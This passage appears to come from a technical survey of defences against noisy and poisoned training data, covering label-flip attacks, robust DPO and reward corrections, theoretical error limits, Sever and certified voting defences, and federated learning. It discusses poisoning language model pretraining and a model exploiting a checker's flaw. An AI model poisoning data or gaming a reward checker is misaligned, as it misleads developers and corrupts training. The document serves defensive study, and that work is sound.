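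The table gives each method's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 in any epoch. "Ambiguous" errors fall mostly on images near a class boundary, as many human errors do. T-Revision is a loss-correction method that refines its estimate of the transition matrix during training. SOP gives each training example extra parameters that can account for a wrong label.

| Method | Random, 20% | Chosen, 20% | Random, 40% | Ambiguous, 40% | Chosen, 40% |
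|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| T-Revision | 89.8% | 77.0% | 86.8% | 78.5% | 57.2% |
| Co-teaching | 89.2% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 92.9% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| SOP | 96.2% | 85.0% | 95.6% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |

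At 20% chosen flips, most of the methods kept much of their advantage over ordinary training, and ProMix was barely affected, but T-Revision lost almost all of its lead. At 40%, DivideMix had lost its 15-point lead over ordinary training, SOP's lead had halved to about 7 points, and ProMix had fallen 10 points behind. At 60%, DivideMix made the damage worse, scoring 28.4% compared with 39.6% for ordinary training.

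Small-loss selection fails here because the usual order of learning reverses. After a few epochs, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones, so the method selects the attacker's labels. Early stopping fails for the same reason. At 40% chosen flips, the best epoch of ordinary training was only 3 points better than the last epochs, compared with 15 points under random noise.

Networks trained in the ordinary way also had accuracy close to the share of correct labels at every level of attack, from 76.8% with 20% of labels flipped to 17.8% with 80% flipped. This would be expected if the network had learned the false labels as a rule and applied that rule to similar test images.

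#### What held up better

RoG, a 2019 method, replaces a trained network's last layer with a classifier built from the typical features of each class, trimming examples with outlying features. On CIFAR-100 with attacker-chosen flips to 40% of the labels, its final accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary training and 40.9% for DivideMix. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was smaller, at 8 points, and disappeared when the attacker flipped 60% of the labels.

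Zhang, Song and colleagues also built a defence against their own attack. They found that the wrong labels had low losses but were more sensitive to small adversarial changes in the labels. Their defence, Robust DivideMix, uses this difference to make its initial selection. It reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack chose and flipped 40% of the labels. The attack had not been adapted to Robust DivideMix, so this result does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

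An attacker also needs a lot of access to flip 20 to 40% of the labels. The experiments do not cover an attacker who controls only 1 or 2% of them, but the results at 20% suggest that the better methods would cope. These methods would be less suitable for poisoned data with correct labels. For example, error-minimising noise gives an image a small loss, so small-loss selection would favour the perturbed images over clean ones.

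### Corrected preference training

Developers of language models have adopted the same corrections. If annotators reverse a share ε of comparisons, conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises

(1 − ε) × loss on the given order + ε × loss on the reversed order

With ε = 20%, the loss on a pair is lowest when the trained model implies an 80% probability that the given order is right. Training therefore stops pushing before the model becomes certain. As *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) points out, an early robust version of DPO gives a biased loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues later removed the bias. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses Natarajan and colleagues' formula:

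[(1 − ε) × loss on the given order − ε × loss on the reversed order] / (1 − 2ε)

This is correct on average, but the loss on a pair keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the labelled order, so a model trained for long enough can memorise the reversed pairs.

Both methods need a value for ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 5 to 20%, which looks low compared with the error rates of 19 to 37% that Gao and colleagues collected for paid annotators. Using a single value also means assuming that obvious and debatable comparisons are equally likely to be mislabeled, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison.

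Newer tests suggest that the global corrections only partly protect against wrong labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Performance declined more slowly with cDPO and rDPO than with plain DPO, but still fell noticeably at the higher rates. The paper's own method did best. It weakens the parts of each update that conflict with the model's current preferences, and limits the influence of extreme examples. Like small-loss selection, this method relies on what the model has already learned, so consistent, deliberately chosen reversals could be harder to handle than random ones.

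Ru and colleagues tried robust fine-tuning on models pretrained on noisy text. They added a term to the loss that makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in the model's features. Average accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points, and a model pretrained on clean text gained almost as much, so the term seems to help training in general more than it corrects for noise.

### Corrected rewards

In reinforcement learning, a checker with false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻ gives a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The corrected reward is

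(*r* − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong solutions (ρ⁺) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ⁻). The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted solution and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct solutions receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

However, the correction can cancel out in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions and divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes any fixed shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without noise. A variant called Dr.GRPO skips the division, so the correction does have an effect there, but it only scales up the weight of the rewards relative to the penalty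 that keeps the model close to its starting point.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two reward models from about 1,500 school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained two small language models with Dr.GRPO. Correcting for the estimated error rates raised accuracy in all four combinations of reward model and language model, by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, came with a reward model that rejected 39% of correct solutions.

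Some of their other results give reason for caution. With artificial noise, one model scored 71.0% when trained on corrected rewards and 65.7% when trained on perfect ones, so the correction must do something besides remove noise. In GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should change nothing, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If these changes are random variation between training runs, the smaller gains may be chance too.

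*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects. If that rate is 20%, each accepted solution gets a weight of 0.2 and each rejected one −0.8. The weights of correct solutions then average zero, so on balance training only makes wrong solutions less likely. A small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers during training to estimate the rate. With this estimate, the correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests from 41.1 to 43.1. It is also less sensitive to errors in the estimate than the ordinary reward correction, which got worse when it overestimated the noise.

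The same paper tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The checker rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others. Training a smaller Qwen model without correction lowered its average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The methods can therefore tolerate errors that are not entirely random.

These methods cannot correct for a flaw that the model learns to exploit, such as a word that the checker always accepts. Once the model includes that word in every solution, all solutions earn the same reward. Rescaling the rewards cannot then separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the developer has to repair the checker.

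## What can be guaranteed when some of the data is hostile

Tests of a defence cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. ProMix, for example, seemed almost immune to wrong labels until an attacker chose 40% of the labels. A proof can cover every attack of a given size, including new ones. If 5% of the data is hostile, no learner with deterministic predictions can guarantee an error much below 5% on every task. The guarantees that developers can compute for neural networks are far weaker than this limit allows. On CIFAR-10, one well-known method guarantees only 50% accuracy once an attacker has added nine images.

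### The lowest error a learner can promise

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who gets hold of each training example with probability λ and can replace it with any input and any label. They proved that, for almost any learning problem, no method can guarantee an error below

λ / (1 − λ)

At λ = 5%, this is 5.3%. The lowest error a learner can promise therefore equals the poisoning budget ε.

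*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof with two messages and two rules. Suppose message A makes up 94.7% of all mail and message B the other 5.3%. Both rules classify A as legitimate, but one classifies B as spam and the other classifies it as legitimate. The attacker controls 500 of the 10,000 training examples. The 9,500 clean examples contain about 9,000 copies of A and 500 correctly labeled copies of B. The attacker turns the other 500 into copies of B with the wrong label.

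The learner now sees B labelled "spam" 500 times and "legitimate" 500 times, whichever rule is true. Any fixed answer on B is wrong under one of the two rules, and the error under that rule is 5.3%. More data would not help, because it would arrive in the same proportions.

This attack requires control of the inputs. If the attacker could only relabel the examples they happened to get, they would control about 26 of the 526 copies of B, and the true label would still have a large majority. Diochnos shows that learning against an attacker limited to relabeling takes no more data than learning under random label noise, and is possible at any noise rate below 50%.

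The proof also relies on a worst-case distribution that puts exactly the weight the proof needs on one input, B, about which the rest of the data give no information. In real data, similar messages often give evidence about B. The limit therefore means that no guarantee can hold for every possible task, but it does not predict how much accuracy a particular spam filter will lose.

#### Tossing a coin

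A learner can halve the limit by answering at random on B. It is then wrong on B half the time under either rule, which gives an error of 2.6%. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but this example shows that the limit does not hold for such rules.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can get its error below half the original limit. Their method reached that half only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a realistic amount of data, it reached six sevenths of the original limit. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reaches half the limit with a moderate number of examples by combining majority votes of up to seven rules. If no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data, a developer can fix the coin tosses in advance, so that each input always gets the same answer, and the error stays about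 the same.

#### Why real classifiers do worse

For fixed answers, a learner can come close to an error rate of λ/(1 − λ) by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples, provided that one of the available rules is perfect and there is enough data. Yet Koh and colleagues raised a spam classifier's error from 2.9% to 23.7% with 3% poison. The classifier was trained on 4,137 e-mails with more than 5,000 features, too little data for such a guarantee. It also minimised the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes, so a few extreme examples could outweigh many ordinary ones.

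Counting mistakes exactly is often impractical. Kearns and Li studied rules that check whether certain features are all present or absent. They showed that approaching the limit quickly with a rule of this kind is at least as hard as improving on the best known methods for set cover, a classic hard problem in computer science.

The limit is also much stricter for a learner trained on examples of only one class, such as an intrusion detector trained only on normal traffic. For the same kind of rule with *n* features, the tolerable share of malicious examples is below the desired error divided by *n* − 1. With 101 features and a desired error of 5%, the tolerable share is below 0.05%.

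### An attacker who also removes examples

Theorists call an attack "nasty noise" if the attacker sees the whole clean dataset and picks which examples to replace. This attacker can remove evidence for the truth as well as add evidence against it. Suppose message B makes up 10% of the mail, or 1,000 of the 10,000 examples. If the attacker relabels 500 of those, the learner is again left with an even split, and the error is now 10%.

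Blanc worked out the lowest error that a learner can guarantee in each case. At λ = 5%, the results are:

| What the attacker can do | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples picked at random | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Choose which examples to replace | 10% | 7.5% |
| The same, but the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed | 10% | 5% |
| Choose which labels to flip | 10% | 5% |

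A developer can move from the second row to the third with a large enough sample of unlabelled inputs that the attacker has not touched, and does not need a full description of the clean inputs. Unlabelled inputs are usually cheaper than labelled ones.

The table leaves out computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two attackers when the learner has to finish in a reasonable time. If a method must work for every distribution of inputs, the two attackers are nearly equivalent. Any efficient method that handles randomly placed replacements can be turned into one that handles chosen replacements at the same λ, with an error higher by about λ.

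The answer changes if the inputs follow one known distribution. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, there are problems that an efficient method can learn accurately when the attacker replaces a randomly selected share λ of the examples. If the attacker instead chooses which examples to replace, no efficient method reaches even 51% accuracy on these problems, even when the attacker replaces only a hundredth as many. Such problems also exist for any fraction smaller than a hundredth. The method for random replacements looks for inputs that appear with two different labels. The attacker must have supplied at least one of the two, which reveals information about the attack. An attacker who chooses what to replace can presumably prevent this by removing the genuine copy.

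Blanc and colleagues also proved that this gap shrinks to a factor of two for methods that ignore contradictory pairs. These artificial problems show what could go wrong, but few developers are likely to encounter one.

### Averages in many dimensions

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. One sufficiently extreme value can move the average anywhere, but the median is much safer. If values follow a bell curve and an attacker adds extreme values on the right until they make up 5% of the data, the median moves by only 0.066 standard deviations.

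This protection weakens as the number of features grows. Taking the median of each feature separately lets the attacker shift every feature by 0.066 standard deviations at once. For *d* independent features, the total distance is 0.066 × √*d* standard deviations, or 6.6 when *d* is 10,000.

Newer estimators avoid this growth by searching for the direction in which the data vary most. The poisoned e-mails that got past the class-centre filter deviated in only one of 5,000 features. If they make up 3% of the data, they raise that feature's variance from 1 to almost 150, so a filter that measures deviation along that direction finds them immediately.

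The same reasoning limits what any attacker can do. To shift the average by a distance *s*, a share λ of poison must lie about *s*/λ away on average, which adds about *s*²/λ to the variance in that direction. If the filter removes examples until the added variance is no larger than the normal variance σ², then

*s* ≤ σ√λ

At λ = 1%, the attacker can move the average by about a tenth of a standard deviation regardless of the number of features, so spreading the poisoned data over many directions doesn't help the attacker.

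### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied this idea to the gradients of a trained model instead of to the data themselves:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the final parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient along that direction.
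5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

Poisoned examples have to cancel the gradients of the clean examples, so if there are only a few, their gradients must be large and point in the same direction as one another.

This catches the point at *x* = 200, *y* = −200 that defeated trimmed regression. The point's error is small, but its gradient is the error multiplied by *x*. The poisoned point gets a score of about 39,800, while each of the 100 clean points gets about 4.

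#### What the proof covers

If the clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction, Sever ends at parameters where the true average gradient is close to zero, with an error proportional to σ√λ. The number of features does not appear in this bound. For a model with a convex loss, such as linear regression, a small gradient means the parameters are nearly optimal. For a neural network, the gradient can also be small at a poor solution, so the guarantee is much less informative.

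The guarantees can also require an enormous amount of data. One theorem for linear regression requires a number of examples proportional to *d*⁵/λ², and with 500 features, *d*⁵ alone is about 30 trillion. Diakonikolas and colleagues used only a few thousand examples in their experiments, so their good results are evidence from testing more than consequences of the proof.

#### Results

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested spam detection on the Enron e-mails, using many settings of the attack algorithm of Koh and colleagues. Without poison, the SVM's error was 3%. With 1% poison, the worst attack on Sever raised the error to 7.3%, while with the other defences it rose to between 13.4% and 20.5%.

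With 3% poison, the worst error under Sever was 13.5%. Sever initially missed some poisoned e-mails because the model classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. Once Sever had removed other poison, the retrained model got these e-mails wrong and their scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had done well against two rounds. A developer facing an unknown attack would not know how many rounds to run, or the true amount of poison, which the experiments used to decide how much to remove.

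In a second test, the task was to predict protein activity from 410 features of candidate drugs. The mean squared error was 1.23 without poison. With 10% poison, it was 1.42 under Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 under the other defences. When there was very little poison, all the methods did better than training on the original data, apparently because they also removed natural outliers.

### A bound on average damage

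Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed approximate upper bounds on the loss an attacker can cause on a particular dataset when the developer removes outliers by a particular method and then trains in the ordinary way. Each bound comes with a candidate attack. If the attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the developer knows the bound is realistic.

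The bound was reassuring for the handwritten digits 1 and 7 and for photographs of dogs and fish. But for film reviews, 3% poison could raise the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the developer filtered the data. All the datasets had two classes, so the number of classes does not explain the difference.

These bounds assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test errors to be close, and that outliers among the clean examples have little effect on the model. They also apply only to the filter and training method they were calculated for. The later attacks by Koh and colleagues, for example, still harmed the dog-and-fish classifier when the developer used other filters.

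### Guarantees for single predictions

Steinhardt and colleagues' bound applies to average performance. Another kind of certificate guarantees that an individual prediction will stay the same unless an attacker changes at least a certain number of training examples. Certified accuracy for a given attack size is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are guaranteed not to change under an attack of that size.

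*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) certifies predictions against label flips. Its method is equivalent to training many classifiers, each on data with a fixed share of labels flipped at random, and taking the most common answer. A few more flips by an attacker barely change the mixture of training sets, so they won't change the answer when the majority is clear. For linear classifiers, the method calculates the result of the vote without training all those models.

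This method greatly reduced accuracy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that the method classified fewer than 60% of MNIST images correctly and that most images had no certificate against 200 flips.

#### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi's own method also covers poisoned inputs. The developer divides the training data into *k* parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes one part and can affect only one vote. In the experiments, the formula for images started from the sum of the pixel values.

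Suppose 150 of 250 models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 40 vote for other classes. An attacker who controls a "cat" model can switch its vote to "dog", which reduces the lead of 90 votes by two. After 45 such switches, the two classes tie at 105 votes each. The prediction is therefore safe against 45 added or removed examples if ties go to "cat", and against 44 if they go to "dog". In a dataset of 60,000 images, 45 is 0.075%. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered image may land in a different part.

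Training must also be repeatable. If the order of the examples or the random starting parameters could vary, an attacker's example might affect other models indirectly. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers in advance.

The next table gives some of their results. The last column is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data and type of attack | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
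|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any additions or removals | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any additions or removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions or removals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any additions or removals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, any additions or removals | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| MNIST, label flips only | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
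| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

More models allow larger certificates, because a certificate can never exceed half the number of models. But each model then has less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models left each with only 200 images, and both accuracy and certificates got worse. Even with 50 models, accuracy is far below the roughly 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches when trained on all of CIFAR-10. Much of that loss comes from the guarantee, though part of it comes from the different network.

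Label flips are easier to tolerate because the images stay trustworthy. The developer can first train a network on all the images without labels, then give each voting model the labels from its own part of the data. If the network has learned good features, each model needs only a few labels. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi used this method to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. This probably worked because the images fall into two groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to name the groups.

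#### How the certificates compare with known attacks

With a budget of 3%, Gradient Canceling adds 1,500 images to CIFAR-10, more than 160 times the nine in the table. The certificate gives no guarantee beyond nine images, but this does not show that ten would do any harm.

For an availability attack, the certificates are also too pessimistic. They allow the attacker to choose a different poison for each test image, but a real attacker has to damage many predictions with the same poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) mentions Hash Bagging, a method that aims to improve guarantees for many predictions together. The paper also describes bagging, where each model trains on a random sample of the data and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

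Voting gives no protection against unlearnable examples, because their owner alters every image. Other certificates cover small changes spread over the whole dataset, but Levine and Feizi found that the total change they cover is tiny. For 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, the largest certificate Weber and colleagues reported covered a total change of 2, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. If a change from black to white counts as 1, noise of 8/255 in every pixel would total about 100 on this measure.

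#### Room for improvement

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models, according to a fixed pattern. Better voting schemes may not add much more. If a learner needs *n* examples to be accurate, a developer with *N* examples can train *N*/*n* good models and tolerate at most half that many changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its central conjecture is true, no defence can beat these voting methods by more than a constant factor when the voting methods use the most data-efficient learner. Developers would then have to look for learners that need fewer examples, as in the tests with unlabelled images.

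Voting is poorly suited to pretraining language models. Splitting the 4.51 trillion web tokens of Dolma 3 among 250 models would leave 18 billion for each, enough to train about 0.9 billion parameters at the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used. Even if all 250 models agreed on an answer, the certificate would cover at most 125 hostile documents, and an attacker could easily exceed that by posting comments on thousands of sites. Voting is better suited to fine-tuning a classifier on top of a trusted pretrained model, because each classifier needs far fewer examples.

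### Training shared among many participants

In federated learning, the training data stay with the people or organisations that own them. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones with a keyboard app. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model, and starts another round.

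The server never receives the examples, so it cannot filter them or check their labels. A hostile participant can flip labels and then train normally, or skip training and send any update. The second option is far more powerful if the server simply averages the updates. Suppose 99 honest participants each send +1 for a parameter. One attacker who sends −99 brings the average to zero, just as one extreme point cancelled a hundred correct ones in the regression example.

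Limiting the size of each update removes most of a hostile participant's power over the average. Suppose no update may exceed 1 in either direction. If 95 honest participants send +1 and five hostile ones send −1, the average is still (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9. Participants who flip labels but train normally send updates of roughly ordinary size, so a few of them would slow the parameter's movement by about a tenth without reversing it.

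The server can also replace the average with a median for each parameter, which gives 1 in this example. But an attacker can shift every parameter's median slightly in the same round, and the total shift grows with the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 5% hostile participants, the earlier formula gives a total shift of up to 66 times the normal spread of a single parameter among honest updates, if the parameters vary independently. Filters that look for the direction of greatest variation would avoid this growth but need more computation.

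Taking the median also discards the updates of honest minorities. If ten participants in 100 use a word that the others never type, their updates might raise a parameter by 1 while the other 90 leave it unchanged. The model would slowly learn the word from the average update, which is 0.1, but it never learns it from the median, which is zero.

How much protection the server needs depends on the share of hostile participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) critically evaluates poisoning attacks on production systems, where this share may be much smaller than in an experiment with a few dozen simulated participants. In a system with a million phones, an attacker needs 50,000 of them to control 5%. If the attacker controls only 1,000 phones, or 0.1%, and the server draws 100 phones at random in each round, about nine rounds in ten would contain no hostile participant.

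Voting can turn this into a guarantee. The developer divides the participants into 250 fixed groups and trains a separate model on each group's data. A hostile participant then affects only one model, however many bad examples or extreme updates it sends. A vote of 150 to 60 would be safe against 44 or 45 hostile participants, rather than 44 or 45 hostile examples. The developer must assign participants to groups based only on who they are, and each group must have enough data to train a useful model. The guarantee also requires participants to be separate people or devices. If an attacker can easily register fake ones, 46 accounts in different groups could be enough to change the result.
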